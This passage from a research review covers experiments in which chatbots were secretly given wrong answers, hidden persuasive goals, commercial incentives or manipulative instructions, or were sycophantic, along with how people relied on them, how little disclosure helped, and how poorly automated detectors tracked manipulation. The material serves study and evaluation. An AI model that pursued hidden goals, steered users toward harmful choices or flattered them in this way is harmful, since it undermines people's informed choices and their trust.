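Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the advice was wrong. People switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). They switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, so they mostly kept their first answer whatever the advice was. Schemmer and colleagues took the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates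 suggest otherwise. High resistance can come from scrutiny or stubbornness, and both ratios are needed to tell which. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, notes that little work has examined whether these measures are valid across different kinds of task.

### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled a chatbot's accuracy without telling participants. Their experiments included 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each consisting of one person answering one question. The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose items each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

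Participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly selected questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. It always included a short justification.

Study 1 was a laboratory experiment with 359 people. Those without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of about 25 points and a loss of about 14. These averages include questions on which people didn't open the chat, and they opened it only a little more than half the time. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

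The common statement that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time comes from the second of these figures. Across all three experiments, including one group in the third that earned money for right answers, the rate was 73.2%. In 19.7% of cases people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the question wrong.

Both rates overstate the chatbot's influence. Shaw and Nave did not collect a first answer, and the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people are most likely to reach on their own. Someone who thought "ten cents", asked the chatbot and read "ten cents" counts as a follower. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of influence because it compares people who had the chatbot with people who didn't.

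Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, though about half its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it.

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, and they count every wrong answer that a participant followed as surrender. But they didn't observe how much scrutiny anyone applied, so a participant who worked through the chatbot's justification and found it convincing is counted the same as one who copied the answer unread. Participants with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, so some lower-scoring participants may have looked for the error and missed it.

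Study 2 gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. The time limit seems to have reduced their ability to correct wrong advice more than their willingness to reject it. Without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but those who rejected the advice were less likely to find the right answer under time pressure. In the combined data, successful rejections made up 6.2% of cases under time pressure, and unsuccessful ones rose to 13.8%.

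### A chatbot that is almost always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which following an AI's advice had little benefit. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. After the first experiment, the researchers replaced the live model with recordings of its answers.

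In the three experiments that measured accuracy, unpaid participants without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with AI got 9.2%. By the paper's answer key, one of the AI's 18 recorded answers (a green turtle) is correct and another (a white football kit with blue trim) arguably is. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, about the same as the participants with AI.

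In the second experiment, people also answered "I don't know" to 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. In the third, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports these results together, but they come from different groups of participants.

The last three experiments also paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. The percentages of correct answers were:

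| Experiment | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 27.6 | 10.0 | 33.4 | 17.3 |
| Study 3 | 27.8 | 10.5 | 26.9 | 16.0 |
| Study 4 (advice appeared automatically) | 27.1 | 7.2 | 27.1 | 14.3 |

In Study 3, payment raised accuracy with AI to only 16.0%. Paid participants with AI declined 7.8% of questions and got the other 76.2% wrong, which under the payment rule is an average loss of 36 cents over six questions. Paid participants without AI lost about three cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

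### Payment as a test of unused resistance

If people resist wrong advice more when paid to be right, at least some of the unpaid people who followed it could have resisted too. The difference between the paid and unpaid groups is an estimate of this unused ability to resist. In Marcoccia and colleagues' data, it was roughly seven percentage points of accuracy, a little over a third of the accuracy lost through access to the AI. Payment also raised the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer, by about six percentage points in Studies 3 and 4 but by less than half a point in Study 2.

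Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 participants, gives a much larger estimate. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice after consulting | 87.6% | 92.2% |
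| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on one question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected wrong advice more than twice as often, a gap of 22 points, without rejecting more of the right advice.

The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Shaw and Nave's 22 points measure rejections by people who had chosen to consult the chatbot, while Marcoccia and colleagues' seven points measure correct answers by everyone with access. Shaw and Nave's gap shrinks to 15 points when it is also measured in correct answers.

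Feedback matters as well, because a participant who follows the chatbot and immediately learns that the answer was wrong also learns that the chatbot can be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues gave their participants no feedback, so their result shows the effect of a motive alone. Shaw and Nave changed the motive and the feedback at the same time, so their data can't separate the two effects.

People were also better able to resist wrong advice on some tasks than on others. Someone who distrusts the chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball problem can work out the right one. But people can't work out what Monica drives if they never noticed, so those who reject the advice often just give a different wrong answer. The useful way to resist was to decline to answer, which few people did.

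Shaw and Nave's larger figure is also harder to interpret. Payment and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points even on the question without a chatbot, so much of the improvement may have come from participants thinking harder. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group still scored 19 points lower than it did without the chatbot, while the unpaid group scored 12 points lower. In Marcoccia and colleagues' Studies 3 and 4, payment made no difference for people without AI, so the gain among those with AI probably came from setting the advice aside. That estimate is therefore smaller but easier to interpret.

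Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to. That fits the people who stopped following the wrong advice when ten cents was at stake. It is less clear for the majority who kept following it, since they may have been unable to see anything wrong with the advice or may have needed a better reason to check. A study of pilots suggests that an incentive may have no effect simply because it is the wrong one. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly affect it, but that pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

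### When following is the right policy

Anyone who follows a good adviser will sometimes follow wrong advice, so an experiment that records only those cases will make a sensible policy look like a mistake. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people who cannot tell an AI's errors from its correct answers should always follow it if it is better than they are on average, and never follow it if it is worse.

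Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of tax deadlines right, a bookkeeper gets 70% right on her own, and she can't tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Her best policy is to always follow the chatbot, which gets her 90% too. But she then follows 100% of the wrong advice and her relative self-reliance is zero, which are the worst possible scores on both measures.

Shaw and Nave agree that deferring can be optimal, and their own results are some evidence that it was reasonable for their participants. In Study 1, they set the chatbot to give wrong advice half the time, yet people with the chatbot still got about 51% of the questions right overall, against 46% for people without it.

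Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But nobody told the participants how bad the tool was, so trusting it may still have been reasonable. Three stronger models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often answered the same questions correctly, except the one about Monica's vehicle, so a person used to those models had some reason to expect a good answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct.

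The defence is weakest for Skitka's students, who knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not. The aid was right 94% of the time, so trusting it could be better than reading the gauges only if the students were too busy to look at them.

Even where following is the best policy, it doesn't amount to consent unless the person has adopted it as a policy. Researchers could ask people beforehand what error rate they would accept in return for the time saved, then compare their replies with the rate they actually got. (How much responsibility falls on a user who always follows is a separate matter, with measures of its own.)

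### Effort and misplaced confidence

A second defence is that checking takes work. Psychologists have long described people as "cognitive misers" who save mental effort where they can. A simple version of the idea is that checking an answer pays only if:

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of checking

If the bookkeeper thinks a date has a 2% chance of being wrong and the fine would be $150, checking saves her $3 on average, so she should skip it if it takes $4 worth of her time. If the fine were $400, checking would save her $8 and she should do it. An unpaid participant in an online survey loses nothing by being wrong, and so has little reason to check anything. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 2 asked for advice less often once money was at stake, on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4, as the formula would predict.

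Two of the findings are hard to explain this way. Someone who knowingly accepts a higher risk of error to save time has no reason to feel surer of the answer, but the participants with AI felt much surer. Their ratings may partly reflect confidence in the chatbot, but that confidence was misplaced too. In the formula's terms, they badly underestimated the chance of error, so any trade they made was uninformed.

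Paid participants in Study 2 who had access to AI answered "I don't know" to fewer than 2% of the questions, even though it took hardly any effort to type and cost them no money under the payment rule. Someone who only wanted to save effort would have used that option far more.

Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat a fluent, confident reply as authoritative and so never feel the doubt that would make them stop and think. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether the cause is fluency, trust in AI or the ease of committing to an answer that is already there. The cause matters for consent because a person who trusts the AI may have decided to rely on it, whereas one who never felt any doubt was never prompted to decide.

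### Physicians trained to expect errors

Film trivia and bat-and-ball puzzles differ greatly from professional work, where people have expertise and something to lose. A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

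Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations altered to include errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points.

The doctors had professional knowledge, other diagnostic resources and recent training in how language models fail. In general terms, they met the knowledge condition for consent better than almost any ordinary user. But they didn't know that a particular recommendation was wrong, and a general course can't supply that knowledge. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. The cases were fictitious, so a missed error could not harm a patient.

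A follow-up trial tested a more specific warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases, and three of the recommendations again contained errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

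This is a different kind of unused resistance, because the doctors had an easier way to find the suspect answers but no new incentive. This doesn't mean they thought harder. A doctor who rejects ChatGPT's diagnosis because the light is red may just have deferred to three models instead of one.

### Making people think first

An alternative is to have the AI explain itself so that users can judge its reasons, but explanations may help people accept good advice without helping them spot bad advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% but barely changed relative self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

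Cognitive forcing is a stronger measure that requires people to think before they can take a system's advice. For example, they may have to commit to an answer first, wait for the advice to appear or request it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that the designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

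Having to request advice is probably the weakest of these. Marcoccia and colleagues made participants request it in their first four experiments but showed it automatically in the last. Unpaid participants almost never said "I don't know" in either case.

Committing to an answer first looks more promising, but it complicates research. Asking people to answer, see advice and answer again is a form of cognitive forcing, so measuring reliance this way may reduce it. Studies of human advisers typically find that people move only about a third of the way towards the advice, and Schemmer and colleagues' participants usually kept their first answer. Shaw and Nave's participants, who could go straight to the chatbot, mostly accepted its answers. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but most people who open a chatbot don't write down their own answer first, so the two-answer method may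 well underestimate everyday reliance.

Forcing also has a drawback when the advice is good, because the bookkeeper has to work out every deadline herself before she can see the chatbot's date, which is usually correct. If she has deliberately chosen to rely on the chatbot, the design overrides that choice. A company could avoid this by making the think-first step optional.

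## Tests of persuasion, hidden goals and warnings

Unlike in the experiments on wrong advice, the operator of a real chatbot may gain something, such as a sale or a vote, when people follow the chatbot's advice. To study this, researchers give a chatbot a goal, hide it from participants, and measure how much participants' beliefs and choices change. In some experiments, they also reveal the goal to some participants to test whether people who know about an influence can resist it.

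### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, on public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. That made nine studies, with 10,101 participants in all. Participants rated their position on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned them to learn from one of three sources:

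- flip cards, written without a chatbot, that favoured one side
- a chatbot with a hidden goal of winning them over to one side, which had instructions not to deceive them or make things up
- a chatbot with the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt

The policy questions were real ones, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves people groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

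Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways. People who started opposed to the promoted side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who started neutral or in favour counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants could then act on their final view by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or giving up or staking part of a small bonus. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper.

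| Outcome | Flip cards | Chatbot with hidden goal only | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
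| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots had their largest effects on beliefs about money. In health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal strengthened beliefs in fewer people than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive and less knowledgeable, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on medical topics made it less engaging to talk to. The effects on action were smaller across all topics, and only petition signing and staking money on an investment rose significantly.

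The paper reports these results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people flipped after talking to the chatbot told to manipulate and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The share who flipped rose from 35% with the cards to 65% with the chatbot, so the ratio does not mean that more than three times as many people flipped.

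The design limits how well these figures measure influence. The cards were one-sided too, so the first column shows the effect of slanted information, which was considerable in health, rather than what people would have done if left alone. The money staked is also an imprecise measure. In finance, participants staked their bonus on the split they finally chose, so someone who rejected the fund the chatbot promoted and felt surer of their own choice would also have raised the figure.

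Participants had few ways to resist. They had to exchange at least five messages with the chatbot, and in the policy studies they could not leave the browser window. The window restriction kept them from discovering that the charities asking for donations were invented, but also from checking anything the chatbot told them. The studies therefore can't show how many people would have looked something up or closed the chat if they could.

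Results from one country were a poor guide to results in another. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more willing to sign, donate or pay, although the sources strengthened fewer of their beliefs. Ranking the countries by action would therefore give a different order than ranking them by change in belief.

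### Judging influence by process or by outcome

Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model check every chatbot reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency, social pressure and maligning a group of people. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not.

The instruction more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two chatbots. The instruction did strengthen more beliefs in finance and change more minds in health, but the paper has no cue counts for those domains.

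Individual cues were no better at predicting how people responded. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with *less* belief change, while maligning a group or casting doubt on other sources was associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a chatbot may turn to guilt when someone is already refusing to change their mind.

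The count is less reliable for borderline cases. On clear examples, the automated judge matched the experts' labels about 95% of the time. On a set of borderline cases, it matched ordinary raters only 57% of the time, and its agreement with experts was not much better than chance. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to hold despite these errors, but a regulator who set a limit of, say, 5% would be relying on a judge that can't label borderline cases reliably.

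Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to measure manipulative cues and outcomes separately. Counting only outcomes misses failed attempts at manipulation. If evaluators counted only cues, they would miss a chatbot that persuaded many people with a one-sided selection of facts.

Neither measure shows whether anyone consented. On policy, the chatbot with only a hidden goal got 46% of the people who opposed its side to switch, mostly without using any of the eight cues. Some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons, but none knew that the chatbot had been told to argue for one side, so they could not have consented to that. This is enough to make the chatbot manipulative if manipulation is defined as hidden influence. Klenk's account supports the same conclusion, because Akbulut and colleagues assigned the side at random and the chatbot would have argued just as hard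 for the opposite one.

### Agents with hidden incentives

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) cites a smaller trial from 2025, which suggested that a hidden goal matters more than the tactics. The trial's 233 participants took on an imaginary user's problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work. For each problem, the researchers designed one option to suit the user best and three to do harm, for instance through a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget.

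Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden incentive to promote one of the harmful options. It earned 100 points for steering the user to that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third agent had the same incentive and a list of established psychological tactics.

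The odds of rating the promoted harmful option above the best one were much higher with either manipulative agent than with the neutral one:

| Type of decision | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 5.24 times | 7.96 times |
| Emotional | 5.52 times | 5.71 times |

The researchers found no clear evidence that the tactics helped overall. Forbidding particular techniques may therefore do little to prevent manipulation, because an operator may get most of the effect just by telling a model what to sell.

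These ratios are mostly larger than Google DeepMind's, but that doesn't mean the agents were more persuasive. The comparison group here had an assistant that was trying to help, whereas DeepMind's comparison group had slanted cards. The participants here were also choosing for somebody else and had nothing of their own to lose.

### Measuring belief change with Puppet

Researchers who want to study manipulation at low cost often use software to find manipulative language in transcripts instead of recruiting participants. Shen and colleagues tested whether such software can measure how much a conversation influenced someone. Their framework, PUPPET, sorts conversations by whether the AI system has a hidden incentive, whether that incentive is harmful or benign, and whether the system tailors its replies to the person.

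They recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK, who each picked an everyday question and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Each question had a matching statement that the hidden incentive would favour. Someone who chose "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to", for example, rated the claim that AI can provide emotional support. The measure of belief change is simple:

Belief shift = rating after the conversation − rating before it

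Both ratings run from 0 to 100. The average shift was about 16 points, ignoring direction. The median signed shift was near zero, so the ratings did not generally move in one direction.

Shen and colleagues then ran detectors from earlier research on all the transcripts and compared the scores with the size of each shift. Of nine scores, only an overall rating of persuasiveness had a significant correlation, and at 0.137 it accounted for about 2% of the variation. Scores for deception, unfairness and manipulative tactics had no significant correlation. The comparison treats someone who moved 20 points away from the chatbot's position the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it, which may hide part of a real relationship. But the correlation with persuasiveness was no stronger when Shen and colleagues took direction into account (0.095).

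They also asked four language models to read each transcript and predict the person's final rating. The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at between 0.38 and 0.46. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. The other three were wrong by about 16, roughly the same error as predicting that nobody would change their mind. A company that has only its chat logs therefore has little idea which users it has influenced, and even less idea which of them would object.

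### Disclosing the influence

People can consent to an influence only if they know about it, and a label is the easiest way to tell them. Labels that only identify the writer as a machine seem to have little effect. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which messages labelled as AI-generated or possibly biased still persuaded people.

A label saying "AI-generated" omits the most important information, the chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared this kind of label with disclosure of the chatbot's purpose. The study took place in Britain in July 2026, the week before a European Union rule on telling people that they are talking to an AI took effect. All participants discussed a political issue with the same persuasive chatbot. One group saw a card and a banner saying "AI-generated". Another saw the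 card with the chatbot's actual instructions on it, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its purpose. Disclosing the purpose reduced persuasion.

Commercial disclosures have fared worse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants set up a savings plan and chose between two providers of the same index fund. One charged less per purchase, and the other took a smaller cut at the end. For any given payment, one provider was cheaper overall however the market moved, but it was hard to tell which.

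Suppose provider A charges €1 per purchase and 4% at the end, while provider B charges €4 and 1%. Someone who pays in €50 a month keeps (50 − 1) × 0.96 = €47.04 of each payment with A and (50 − 4) × 0.99 = €45.54 with B, before any market gains or losses. B is better for payments above €100. Greubel and colleagues used the same fee structure and had a chatbot promote a randomly chosen provider.

In a study by Greubel and colleagues, a neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The effects were practically the same in another group, who were told that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. Human advisers on commission also swayed people, but less. When they promoted the worse provider,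 the share choosing the better one fell by 13.6 points less than it did with the bank's chatbot.

If each provider was equally likely to be the promoted one, the neutral chatbot left people about three points worse off on average than no advice. Their position was similar to the judge's in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, where the prosecutor changes the verdicts without making them more accurate.

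It is hard to believe that the customers who took the worse fund knew about the bank's conflict of interest and accepted it. The funds tracked the same index and differed only in their fees, so customers had no reason to prefer the more expensive one. They probably either trusted the chatbot despite the disclosure or could not work out how to correct for its bias, since a customer can know that an adviser is biased without knowing which fund is cheaper.

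Shopping leaves more room for doubt, because some shoppers may simply have liked what they picked. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), two studies with 2,012 participants, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored product when it appeared in ordinary search results. When a chatbot listed sponsored products first, 26.8% did, and when it actively promoted them, 61.2% did. Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them throughout. Greubel and colleagues report that explicit disclosure did not significantly reduce the effect.

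Others may never have noticed the label. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early test of advertising inside chatbot replies, 60 participants were shown a disclosure modelled on the one in Google's sponsored search results. Four clicked on it, 27 noticed it without clicking, and 29 didn't notice it. Some participants recognised the advertising from the replies themselves and told the chatbot to leave it out.

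Two differences may explain why disclosure worked for politics but not for shopping or funds. The political disclosure was far more specific, giving the chatbot's position and method rather than a general conflict of interest. Participants could also easily resist by keeping the opinion they came with, whereas someone choosing between two unfamiliar funds has no earlier opinion to go back to. Both explanations fit the trials with doctors, where a warning about a particular diagnosis improved scores even among people who had taken a general course on AI errors. No experiment has yet varied the two factors separately.

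### Teaching people how chatbots work

Fan and colleagues tested a 15-minute online tutorial called LLMimic. The user plays the part of a language model in training, predicting words, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that earn the highest reward. The tutorial also shows how models come to use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

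Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money out of them by any means, and one helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels. The odds of giving in were 42% lower after the tutorial (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). If half of untrained people gave in, about 37% of trained people would. The interval almost reaches 1, so the true effect could be very small.

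The tutorial also raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but people with higher scores were no better at resisting, so the questionnaire didn't measure what helped them resist. Trained participants gave in less often to all three chatbots, including the one collecting for children. Fan and colleagues accept this as a possible limitation, though they found some signs of discernment, since among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the swindler. For consent, a general fall in compliance is ambiguous, because a person who turns down a request she would have been glad to grant hasn't exercised better control over her choices.

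Self-reported knowledge of AI looks even less protective in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). The study's 407 British participants read about an invented city that needed flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. Participants who reported greater familiarity with AI were more likely to end up against the experts, although they rated the assistant's competence lower. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such people may overrate their ability to judge an AI's advice. The scale for familiarity may also have measured confidence as much as knowledge.

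The experiment mainly tested two features that people often suspect of making chatbots too persuasive. Half of the assistants were warm, with emojis and praise for the user's question, a mild form of sycophancy. Half tailored their explanations to the user's job or hobbies. All the assistants used the same arguments.

The plain assistant, neither warm nor tailored, reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or tailoring alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. These differences did not detectably change decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it came to agree with the experts.

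The 54% to 60% does not isolate the effect of a plain chatbot, because the plain assistant ended every answer by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered it without an assistant. The city was also imaginary, and neither side was right. The comparison between assistants is still sound, and it suggests that a rule against emojis, flattery or personal touches would not have protected anyone in this task.

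### Benchmarks without users

Developers can't run a trial with thousands of people every time they change a model, so they also use automated benchmarks, in which software sends a model a fixed set of prompts and scores the replies. DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns, which according to Akbulut and colleagues include sneaking, sycophancy and tactics to keep the user talking. HumanAgencyBench, also from 2025, scores how well an assistant supports its user's control. One language model writes simulated user requests, and another grades the replies on six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and keeping social boundaries.

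Benchmarks like these are useful for comparing models and checking whether a model has become worse before release. They measure what the model tends to write. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation involves two parties and succeeds only if a person changes their view, which a benchmark cannot measure.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for human participants. When Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participant, the share of chatbot replies with manipulative cues roughly doubled, to 64.5% when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. Fan and colleagues note a similar distortion in an OpenAI test in which one model tries to get money from another. The first model succeeded up to 57% of the time, but only 32.4% of the untrained human participants in their own study paid.

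Better simulation would make those figures more accurate, but they still wouldn't be evidence of consent. Akbulut and colleagues wrote each simulated user's level of resistance into its instructions, telling some to accept the assistant's advice and others to challenge it, so a simulated user who yields has done what the researchers asked. Consent also depends on facts about the user that don't appear in the model's reply. A user who asked the assistant to make up her mind for her has authorised the reply "You should take the job", but the same reply is an intrusion if she wanted help with her spelling. HumanAgencyBench would probably mark the reply down in both cases for taking over an important decision.

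### Refusal and debriefing

Participants in these experiments could nearly always refuse what the chatbot asked for. They could keep their opinion, pick the other fund or give nothing to the charity. But most couldn't opt out of the persuasion attempt, because the researchers assigned them a chatbot with a goal, often set a minimum number of messages, and offered no version without the goal. Fan and colleagues' hotel task was a partial exception, since participants could talk to the booking assistant as little as they liked.

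This gap is serious because, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, people who yield to an influence they know about may have had no alternative to it. Suppose 60% of shoppers bought the sponsored product after a clear warning. That would be much better evidence of acceptance if they could have switched to a neutral assistant with one click. Adding the switch would take an experimenter very little effort.

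The other gap is that the studies collected participants' views only before the debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues asked all their survey questions first, then debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure they had understood. Thousands of people then knew how a system had tried to influence them and what they had done in response, and people need to know both before they can endorse the influence. Shen and colleagues also collected ratings and written reflections first and explained the hidden incentive last.

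The timing of a consent question matters, because people may not understand an influence until someone explains it fully. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the debriefing described the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, and participants found it more informative than the labels they had seen while shopping. If the researchers had asked before the debriefing whether participants accepted the influence, participants would have been answering about something they only half understood.

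Research on nudging has come closer to filling both gaps. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life, with one answer already selected. They told some people about the preselected answer beforehand and others afterwards, and then let them change their choices. The preselected answers still had an effect. Keeping a choice after learning what shaped it is some evidence of endorsement, though people may also keep an answer because they dislike changing it.

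### Consent to the study

All of this research may itself influence people without their consent, which is the problem it studies. Participants agree to take part, but researchers can't tell them beforehand about the influence they want to measure without altering it. An ethics board's approval makes this consent valid under the institution's rules. By Faden and Beauchamp's stricter standard, however, the participants did not authorise the influence, because they didn't know about it.

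The usual safeguards reduce the harm but also limit what the studies can show. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme and high-stakes topics, and warn that their results may underestimate manipulation where more is at stake. The 2025 trial excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might be the easiest to manipulate. Fan and colleagues told participants that the scenarios were simulated and that nobody would take their money, so the participants' payments of up to $100 were imaginary.

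Shen and colleagues describe their study as "authorized deception", which in research ethics usually means that participants agree in advance to being misled about some aspect of a study and learn afterwards what it was. This is broad consent, a little like a patient letting a doctor make all the decisions, and it is better than none. But people who expect a trick may be harder to persuade, in which case the results would understate what happens to unsuspecting users. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the general warning to a random half of their participants, but the other half would then be misled without having agreed to it.

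## Experiments on chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can influence people by agreeing with what they already think, even if it has no sponsor or hidden goal. Several experiments suggest that this makes people more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise. An October 2026 experiment found that a flattering chatbot drew people with opposite inclinations closer together. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers defined agreement differently and used different comparisons.

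### What counts as sycophancy

Early research counted how often a model agreed with claims that anyone can check, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study a broader behavior they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user says, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you".

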